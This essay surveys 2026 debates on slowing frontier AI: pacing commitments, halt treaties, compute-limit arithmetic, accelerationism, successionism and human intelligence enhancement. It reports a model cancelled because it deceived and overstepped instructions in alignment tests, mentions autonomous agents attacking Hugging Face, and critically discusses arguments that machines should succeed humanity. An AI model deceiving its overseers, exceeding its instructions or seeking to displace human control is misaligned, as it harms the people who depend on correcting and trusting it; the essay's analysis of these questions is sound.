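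In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. People had expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model did badly in alignment tests because it resorted to deception more readily than its predecessors and more often overstepped its instructions to get a task done (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

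This is fairly good evidence that a company will accept some commercial cost for safety, and Jackson gives OpenAI credit for it. But he thinks no private company should be making such a decision. Another company, or the same one in a worse financial year, might apply a lower safety standard. The cost was also modest, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so was giving up an upgrade, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failure like this would also have obliged other developers to stop related work.

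### A speed limit of fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's further conditions that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

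Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law.

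Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the second. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car in either case.

Häggström supposes that AI reaches the critical level six generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. The proposed law might provide some of that time, since six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of his range. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because engineers and older models would go on working during each wait.

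### Proposals for a halt

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Those who favour a halt would instead require developers to establish safety before going beyond a set level.

The shortest such proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, how to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. This vagueness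 probably helped it attract people who would never have agreed on a treaty, but a government could not apply the statement as it stands.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted such a treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to place it under monitoring. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them running constantly at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach the training limit, so the draft can leave smaller clusters unmonitored.

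Under MIRI's draft, member states would enforce the rules in their own territory, and a shared technical body would verify that they did. The halt would last until development could proceed without the dangers that prompted it. MIRI conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting AI systems according to their properties. Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one of these is usually manageable. AlphaGo, for instance, plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. Systems with two need much more care. He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

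Aguirre would do this partly by limiting compute. Governments would require developers to account for the processing power they use, and would set hard caps on both training and running a model, since a model that runs on enough hardware can work much faster than anyone could supervise. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and security features built into the chips. Anyone who developed a system combining the three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. More limited systems would face lighter regulation and have safe harbours from that liability. National governments could start at once, with international agreements to follow. Aguirre would let people build more powerful and independent systems once they had the scientific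 understanding and institutions to do so safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

Aguirre's examples of successful restraint, including space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, don't answer Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts about relinquishing a whole technology, because in each case people gave up one use of a technology and kept the rest. He proposes the same for AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want from AGI, including faster medical research, though some cures would take longer than with AGI.

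He would allow quite powerful tools if people stayed closely involved in the tools' important decisions and if any autonomous system came with a guarantee. The guarantee would be a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical engineering. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that, say, a person can always switch the system off. Machines have become far better at producing such proofs since he wrote. But someone still has to define "switch off" correctly, and formal definitions can go wrong. The early formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, depended on a value nobody had chosen.

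Aguirre's line has also become harder to draw. In March 2025 he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on general-purpose models and had considerable autonomy. A halt on his terms might now have to begin by restricting systems that people already use, which is politically much harder than banning systems that no one has yet.

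### Red lights, green lights and better algorithms

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) explains why such limits are difficult. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. His basic argument for restraint is that if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than building it, people need some way to wait, and that anyone who rejects restraint in every circumstance has no plan for that case.

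In a system of restraint, Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting, which means halting further progress, from green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler, because inspectors need only check that nobody is training a forbidden system. To green-light a model, an international body has to judge whether it is safe, which probably requires detailed knowledge of how its developers made it. Countries that distrust each other would then have to share algorithms and other secrets. If security is so poor that rivals can steal the secrets anyway, sharing them gives little away, but otherwise governments may refuse. They could agree on a red light first and leave approvals for later. Carlsmith warns that if the red light can't hold for long, the question of approvals will soon become urgent.

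How long a limit on compute holds depends partly on algorithms. Compute is convenient to control because advanced chips are physical objects from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are ideas, which are much harder to monitor, and better ones let developers do more with the same chips. Any compute that escapes the limits therefore becomes more powerful every year.

Suppose a halt freezes the largest training runs at today's level, and a developer elsewhere has secretly kept 1/81 of the compute used at today's frontier. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimated. After one year the hidden developer can do what would take 1/27 of the frontier's compute with today's methods. After two years the figure is 1/9, after three it is 1/3, and after four the developer has reached today's frontier without buying a single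 chip. In general, a developer with a fraction c of frontier compute catches up after t years, where

t = log(1/c) / log(g)

and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Cutting the hidden compute to a third of its size buys only one more year. Slowing the research is much more effective. If g falls from 3 to 1.5, the same developer needs almost eleven years. If the developer can also replace old chips with ones that deliver 1.5 times as much computation for the same money each year, the yearly gain rises to 4.5 and the time falls to just under three years.

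By the same arithmetic, a fixed legal cap on compute permits more capable systems every year, so a government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year. Limits that affected only a few companies at first would soon apply to university laboratories.

The example assumes that the hidden developer knows the best algorithms and that they keep improving at the same rate. A halt would probably slow this improvement, because researchers test new methods with large experiments, but existing AI systems could do some of the research. This uncertainty is reason to doubt any confident figure for how long a halt could last, but it also explains why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. A halt that limited only compute would probably last years rather than decades.

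### Objections to slowing down

Many critics object that rivals will not slow down. Anthropic has made a version of this argument, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. If several companies hold that position, each is waiting for evidence about the others, which embedded evaluators could provide.

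Evaluators in California can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing, but *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone, because only one country can currently produce a frontier model. It argues that the case for a global agreement assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. The paper defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, so a single country can do it.

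This reply works for a short delay. If the American lead is a year, a six-month delay uses up half of it, and perhaps more if Chinese companies can learn from American models or steal them. The reply does not support an indefinite halt by one country, because whoever continued would eventually take the lead. Aguirre would answer that the lead is worth little, because a race to AGI between the United States and China only decides which of them loses control to superintelligence first. Much of the disagreement over halting depends on how likely people think it is that such a system can be controlled. Aguirre's answer is persuasive if nobody can control it, but someone who thinks there is a fair chance of doing so has reason to care a great deal about who builds it first.

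A second worry is about who would gain power from a slowdown. Carlsmith is most concerned that international restraint would centralise AI development, especially if it included green-lighting, since whoever grants approval decides who may build such a powerful technology. He also fears that restraint could unwisely give authoritarian governments an advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar concern about companies. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a slowdown, so it would benefit greatly from rules that kept companies in their current positions. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that anyone can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

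Aguirre replies that AGI would concentrate power far more than a ban on it would, either in the companies and governments that controlled it or in the machines themselves. He suggests spreading the benefits of permitted AI through public and nonprofit developers and partial public ownership of the large companies. He thinks releasing models openly wouldn't solve the problem, because users can remove the safeguards. His comparison seems right if the halt works, but a failed halt could leave the world with both a powerful licensing body and a secret AGI project.

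Limits can also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when they end. If researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year during a four-year ban on larger training runs, a developer who then repeated today's largest run could get 81 times as much from it. If chips also improved 1.5-fold a year, the same budget would go about 410 times as far. Carlsmith calls such a build-up an overhang, and worries about its effect on a society that has had no chance to adapt. The obvious remedy is to lift the limits in stages and test the models at each stage, as Amodei's checkpoints would, but that takes discipline when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. Pacing largely avoids the problem because models keep improving in smaller steps, and a halt that also slowed research would leave a smaller overhang.

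Investors have paid for chips and data centres expecting much more capable models, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling them it could address a market worth 30 trillion dollars. Aguirre thinks a large industry would survive his caps, because smaller models would still need huge numbers of chips and companies would compete to make models better and more specialised instead of bigger. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that an expensive race to build the largest models may not be the best way to attract investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its speed limit. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have agreed with Häggström that 14 days hardly mattered. A true halt would test investors much more, and companies whose value depended on the halt ending would have strong reason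 to lobby against it.

Delay also harms people, including those who die when faster medical progress might have saved them, and Bostrom has tried to model this harm. Carlsmith thinks that despite the harms and obstacles, there is still a case for "building the brakes", by which he means giving people the option to stop in case they find stronger evidence that they must. One can support that option without deciding whether to use it now. Chip tracking, evaluators and legal authority to delay a model would all take time to set up, and a government that waited for a catastrophe would have to improvise them, much as the US government improvised in June.

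### What people could do with the time

Slowing AI limits how capable models become, not how much they produce, so it helps comprehension less directly than one might expect. If every laboratory had stopped training in December 2026, the existing models could still have written proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. A halt would at least give people time to work through the proofs that no expert has vouched for, and to learn how one generation of models behaves and what mistakes it typically makes before the next arrived. Whether they would do so depends on what universities and journals reward. Advice from today's models may already be good enough to discourage learning in the way Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

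A treaty that banned research on better algorithms would deliberately keep some knowledge from people, and inspectors would have to decide which papers violated the ban. People who accept this tradeoff usually think they are giving up a small part of science to keep their role in the rest.

The benefit of delay for inheritance depends almost entirely on alignment research. Later minds are more likely to care about what humans know and value if developers have learned how to give a machine lasting aims and check that they succeeded. Amodei's extra year or two would help a lot if this research advances mainly with time and the study of current models, but may help little if it needs a new idea. Some supporters of a halt would therefore use the halt to raise human intelligence first.

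Slowing AI does most for direction, because choosing the pace is part of directing the technology. So far, a few executives have made most of the choices, with occasional interventions by the White House. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The assembly could first consider what people want from AI, and then how soon they can have it. It would be unable to withhold chips or send inspectors, so governments and companies would first have to agree to follow its decisions.

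## Letting the machines go ahead

People who would rather let AI advance have very different reasons. Accelerationists want faster AI because they think it will be good for people. Successionists think machines may properly take humanity's place. Supporters of "d/acc" would speed up only the technologies that protect people or give them more control over their own lives. All three distrust plans to put AI under central control, which may be why critics often treat them as one group, but they disagree about who should end up in charge.

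### Faster AI for people's sake

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Andreessen (2023), is a well-known case for acceleration. It starts from the claim that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, Andreessen argues, long-run growth has to come from technology, which depends on intelligence. He concludes that AI can help with almost any problem and that slowing it down leads to deaths that faster AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

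Fortune (2023) linked the manifesto to effective accelerationism, a loose online movement for speeding up technology, and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Some people now propose limits that could slow it there indirectly. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks developers to give up self-improving AI but keep building specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith suspects that doing without general systems would sacrifice more than supporters of such plans hope. He estimates that about 60 million people die each year, and Bostrom's case for moving quickly depends on how many of those deaths safe superintelligence could prevent. Hurrying could also kill people, and *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues against building superintelligence, adds that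 nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for a possible cure.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labour, simple models predict that economies will grow about ten times as fast, and AI will then produce nearly all new technology, so stopping it would mean stopping progress in general. This is a good argument that a pause would sacrifice a lot, but electricity could not design its own successor, and its accidents were local. The argument also implies that a pause would do the least harm early on, before the economy depends on AI.

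Many supporters of a pause want the same abundance. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which proposes a temporary pause by the United States and China, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". The two sides differ mostly over how likely a disaster is. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) criticises Amodei's call to slow down and calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect".

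Andreessen expects people to stay in charge. He writes that "all the machines work for us", but this is more a hope about alignment than an argument for it. He does argue that people will stay employed, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. But this works because the surgeon can't be copied. If a hospital can copy its best machine for the price of chips and electricity, it can have one copy operate and another type. If the typing copy costs fifty cents an hour, nobody will pay a secretary much more than that. The secretary still has a comparative advantage, but, like Britain's horses, she may not be able to live on what it earns her.

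Silicon Florist's *a16z releases techno optimist manifesto* (2023) quotes a passage in which Andreessen concedes that machines make decisions for people, but thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. Someone who no longer needed to earn a living could study whatever she liked, but she would still have no say in what the machines investigated.

### Whether a pause would end the boom

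A newer argument against pausing is that it would cut off investment. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy on 30 November 2026, argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to deliver more computation for the same money. The other is rising investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. On this view, a pause would frighten investors and funding would collapse, leaving only Moore's law. Superintelligence might then never arrive. The post claims that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", so wolajacy considers this outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

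The yearly growth rates from Genewein and colleagues (1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending, threefold for algorithms) give a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needs a thousand times today's effective computing power. The table does not include the length of the pause itself.

| What happens after the pause | Yearly growth | Years needed |
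|---|---|---|
| Everything grows as it does now | 11.25-fold | about 2.9 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | about 4.6 |
| Spending drops by nine-tenths, then stays flat | 4.5-fold | about 6 |
| Spending drops by nine-tenths and only chips improve | 1.5-fold | about 23 |

The length of the delay depends mainly on algorithms, which wolajacy does not count as a separate force. If algorithms keep improving, a 90% fall in spending causes a delay of about three years. If they stop improving when the money goes, the delay is about twenty years, which is far from permanent but still terrible, because 1.2 billion people would die in that time at today's rate.

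Choosing between these cases requires knowing how much more a fixed budget bought each year, separately from how fast budgets grew. wolajacy points to a graph in which the apparently exponential progress disappears after correcting for investment. If that holds across many abilities, it is good evidence that money mattered most in the past. But it would not show that algorithms stop improving without new money, especially now that AI systems can do some of the research.

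One would also need to know how long investors would stay away after a pause. Morrison (2025), in an essay for UnHerd, dates the first "AI winter", when funding dried up, to about 1974 to 1980 and the second to about 1998 to 2005, so each lasted six or seven years. Most histories put the second roughly a decade earlier. Those winters followed broken promises, whereas a pause would interrupt a technology that already worked, so investors would have more reason to come back. But they would also have to replace far more money. *We need a hardware moratorium now* estimates that stopping the race in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital, and since then the largest technology companies have become major funders.

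Sales to AI companies help pay for better chips, so chip progress depends on the AI boom more than the argument assumes. A halt could also target chips, as Krueger (2026) argues it must in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*. Then even Moore's law might not continue, and the delay could be longer than any in the table.

The boom may also end without a pause. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), an investor reports that AI shares are falling sharply because infrastructure spending is unsustainable, even as the technology improves faster than ever. Most AI start-ups have few staff and spend nearly everything on processors, so they can't cut jobs to save money until the market recovers. This supports wolajacy's view that the funding is fragile. But if a crash is coming anyway, a pause would cause only part of the delay.

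The design of the pause matters too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training larger models, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't pause too. Its teams would stay together, and it could go on selling its existing models. Ralston notes that businesses have only begun to use today's models, so there may be plenty to sell.

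A pause might become permanent for political reasons instead. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would, in practice, ban AI development indefinitely. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that development would stay paused for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades even if governments wanted it to, partly because a change of leadership could take a country out of the agreement. A pause seems most likely to become permanent when nobody has said what would end it. Carlsmith prefers rules that set a safety standard for each new stage, and warns against standards so high that people ignore the risks of waiting.

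### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in 2023 as an alternative to both acceleration and central control. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or differential. He objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely (quoted in Unchained). *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists computer security, defence against disease, neurotechnology, decentralized AI and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out together what is true, among the fields to speed up. His update, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), added democracy to the definition.

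Better ventilation fits Buterin's plan well, because it would protect people from both natural and engineered germs and seems hard to use in an attack. An AI that finds software flaws fits less well, because defenders have to find and repair nearly all the flaws while an attacker needs only one. Decentralized AI raises a similar problem. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that freely available models catch up with the leading ones within a few months to a couple of years, and that the leading companies' precautions then stop mattering. Anyone who wants to spread AI widely therefore needs the defences in place by then. The plan identifies which work to speed up, but general AI could still advance faster than the defences.

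His more recent remarks are about direction. In February 2026, after a developer described building an autonomous agent, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. An agent that works alone for a month can go far wrong before anyone corrects it. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom to act. These aims would protect both comprehension and direction, as long as companies accepted slower agents.

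### Machines as humanity's heirs

The most familiar image of succession comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns by trial and error), calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. He recommends meeting it with courage and pride. Even if he is right that AI is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome or hasten it. People go to great lengths to postpone death, which is also inevitable.

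Sutton also makes a moral argument, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This is a serious point if machines can suffer, but people could have a duty to treat them decently without having to give them control of the future.

The writer and podcast host Daniel Faggella asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity and how to create one. His interview with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is part of a series on these questions. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes a worthy successor as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly hand over control.

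*Alignment and succession*, a critique of these ideas, separates the claim that human judgement should no longer steer the future from the claim that a universe with AIs and no living things could be as good as ours or better. The second claim requires AIs to have experiences that matter. Someone could accept either claim without the other. According to the critique, a mild version of the first, in which incorruptible AIs make new kinds of government possible, is quite reasonable.

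The critique objects more strongly to attempts to name a single thing that a successor should maximise. One candidate is complexity, but on one standard mathematical definition a string of random digits is as complex as anything can be. Faggella uses his own word, "potentia", for what should be maximised. The critique also imagines someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A reader replied that this is just a bad improvement, and described a better forest with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. That forest does sound better, but the reader designed it around what people enjoy, so the example supports letting machines improve the world for people more than it supports letting them replace people.

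### What human writing passes on

Part of the appeal of Moravec's image is that children carry something of their parents forward. For today's AI, one can set the thought out as an argument:

1. Developers train current AI on the human written record.
2. A system trained on that record carries it forward.
3. So if such systems succeed humanity, human knowledge survives.

The first premise is largely true of today's language models but may not stay true. Sutton himself expects future AI to learn from its own experience, which he thinks will be much more powerful. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes him showing a video of a baby exploring its toys to illustrate what language models lack. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. If the heirs learn from their own experience, they may owe very little to human writing. The record is also incomplete, since nobody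 has written down everything an experienced doctor notices during an examination.

As for the second premise, a model learns patterns from its training text rather than storing the text as a library does, and it usually learns common patterns better than rare ones. Suppose developers train each generation of models mainly on the previous generation's output, and each generation keeps 95% of what the last one knew about some obscure subject. After twenty generations, about 36% would be left. Developers could prevent this by training on the original texts, but only if someone still thought those texts worth keeping.

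The conclusion also obscures the difference between having knowledge and caring about what the people who produced it cared about. A historian can know exactly which rites an Aztec priest performed and why they mattered to him without wanting to perform one. Similarly, a machine could know all of medicine and not care whether patients live. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from models presumably trained on a great deal of text about why people shouldn't break into computers. Training a machine on text about human values probably makes it easier to give it those values, because it at least knows what they are. But someone still has to make it care about them, which is the alignment problem that successionists might have hoped to avoid.

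Successionists can reply that values have always changed between generations. One reader of *Alignment and succession* feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and doesn't expect either to be closer to present values than the other. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants human values to stay fixed. Most parents don't expect their children to agree with them about everything, and few people today would want to return to their ancestors' views on slavery.

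But human generations overlap, so the old can argue with the young and sometimes persuade them. Children also get hungry, feel pain and need company, as their parents did, which probably limits how far their values can drift. Machines need not share any of this. The choice may also come within a few years, and it would then affect people alive now who never agreed to it. Our distant descendants might well turn out just as strange as machines, but a society that changes slowly has many chances to notice a mistake.

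Another reader imagines people who come to know a future AI well, find it wiser and kinder than themselves, and choose it as their descendant instead of having children. The reader asks why we shouldn't believe this now if they will be right to believe it in fifty years. But they would have fifty years of evidence about what such an AI was like, which nobody has yet. Their choice also would not bind neighbours who wanted children.

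### People who are alive but uninvolved

If succession went as well as it could, inheritance would be complete. The machines would preserve the whole human record, care about people and look after them, while people would no longer do research or make important decisions.

People could in principle still understand science, since machines would make excellent, patient teachers. Go players kept learning after programs surpassed them, and even got better. But Go has fixed rules and tournaments that only people may enter, so skilled players can still win prizes. Scientific theories change, and a person who spent ten years mastering one might find that machines had replaced it several times. Some people would study anyway, for pleasure, but it is harder to see why enough of them would do so to check the machines' work.

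People would no longer set the direction, even if the machines chose well. The machines might consult people's wishes, as good parents consult a child's, and might even leave people a veto. But people can't sensibly veto what they don't understand, so the veto would soon be of little use once they lost comprehension. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Acceleration could leave people in that position, with machines in place of the state, without anyone having argued for succession. *Alignment and succession* describes one way people could gradually lose influence, in which officials follow a machine's advice because nobody can then blame them for the result.

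People who hope for a worthy successor should also worry that humans might stop understanding and deciding things before the handover, because then nobody could judge whether the successor was worthy.

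## Raising human intelligence by biological means

The best-known plan for using a halt to make humans smarter comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes first shutting down the companies developing frontier AI. Biologists would then enhance some people until they were one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A large number of these researchers would spend years or decades on alignment before anyone built a superintelligence.

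Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare them to alchemists, who kept believing, wrongly, that they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because experiments keep contradicting a bad theory until they give it up, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. It is possible to work out a correct theory from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity, mostly by thinking hard. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers could do this reliably, by noticing when they were rationalising and expecting an idea to work only when it would.

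An alternative is to ask AI systems to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to do so would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its proposal. The second objection still applies after the proofs of 2026. Lean could certify those proofs because mathematicians had already defined exactly what the theorems meant, but nobody has defined what it means for a machine to care about people.

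The plan's assumption that greater intelligence would bring better judgement is one of its weaker steps. Very clever scientists also cling to their theories. The genetic tools now available predict results on cognitive tests, which mostly reward solving problems with known answers, and nobody knows whether people who were far better at these tests would be equally good at noticing their own mistakes.

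In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a flat "No". They compare the idea to competing with the Ford Model T by building cyborg horses with 1908 technology. A horse with enough machinery might in principle keep up with a racing car, but engineers would have fast cars long before they could build such a horse. Enhancement can therefore complement a halt in AI development but not replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure that enhancement would work, and they would happily cooperate on a halt with people who oppose enhancement altogether.

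### How much smarter

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project sets a more exact target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), which proposes creating many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this corresponds to an IQ of about 205. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

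He argues that handling the creation of AGI well will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He would stop at seven standard deviations because each further change to the way humans develop adds risk. But he doesn't base that number on an estimate of how hard the problems are, so four might be enough, or seven too few. It is also unclear what seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205, would mean in practice, since there is nobody at that level to calibrate the test on. He labels his table comparing the methods "made-up numbers".

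Benson-Tilsen discusses "Algernon's law" as a possible reason evolution hasn't already made humans more intelligent. Under this law, if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change would probably have had no effect on our ancestors' reproduction or reduced it. He sees several ways around this. A brain that used more energy would have been a serious burden when food was scarce, but the extra energy hardly matters now. People may also want higher intelligence even if it comes with fewer children. And natural selection removes slightly harmful mutations only slowly, so deliberate selection could remove more of them. A simple drug still seems unlikely to raise intelligence, because evolution could easily have made the same chemical change.

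### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would give results soonest, but the ones available today look very weak. Benson-Tilsen briefly dismisses nootropics (drugs meant to improve thinking) and brain training. He is less certain about stimulating the brain with magnetic fields. It might remove something that holds a person back, but he doubts it would raise the limit of their insight, since people sometimes reach their best without it. He cites no trials, so this is an informed guess. He thinks preventing lead poisoning would do a lot of good but would not produce anyone cleverer than the cleverest people now.

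Editing the genes in an adult's brain cells might do more. He optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing molecules would have to reach a huge number of cells, and they would miss many and damage some DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is growing, and adults are past the age for some kinds of learning.

Surgeons might instead transplant more than a hundred million laboratory-grown neurons, but nobody knows how to grow good enough ones or whether they would connect usefully. Another idea is to find signalling molecules that restore adults' childhood capacity to learn. These might have little effect if the adult brain has already pruned the long-range connections that such learning needs.

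### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is already on sale. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and has to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. A testing company can read each embryo's DNA and rank the embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and b₁ is the average difference in test results associated with each copy. Researchers estimate these weights by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people.

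A variant's weight can be misleading. If the variant happens to be common in families that read to their children a lot, its weight will include the effect of the reading. Siblings grow up in the same home, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies each child receives, so differences between siblings are much better evidence that a variant matters. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, points out that embryo selection is the use for which accuracy within families is relevant.

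Polygenic scores predict less accurately within families, but estimates of the loss vary. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* attributes about half of their predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes to differences between families. A newer score loses less accuracy. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its correlation with a reasoning test was about 0.41 among unrelated people and about 0.36 within 4,642 sibling pairs. The test was short and noisy, and correcting for that raises the sibling correlation to about 0.46.

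The average benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = i × r × s

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group typically exceeds the group's average, about 1.54 for ten embryos. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings is s. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so half of the total variance of 225 lies within families, which makes s the square root of 112.5, or about 10.6 points. The score's correlation with IQ within families is r. If r is 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 points.

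Nucleus Genomics, an American company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, published a larger number, 14.3 points, in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the gap the company expects between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the test, the expected score is the average of the ten, so the gain from choosing the best embryo is only half as large, and Nucleus itself puts it at about 7.2 points.

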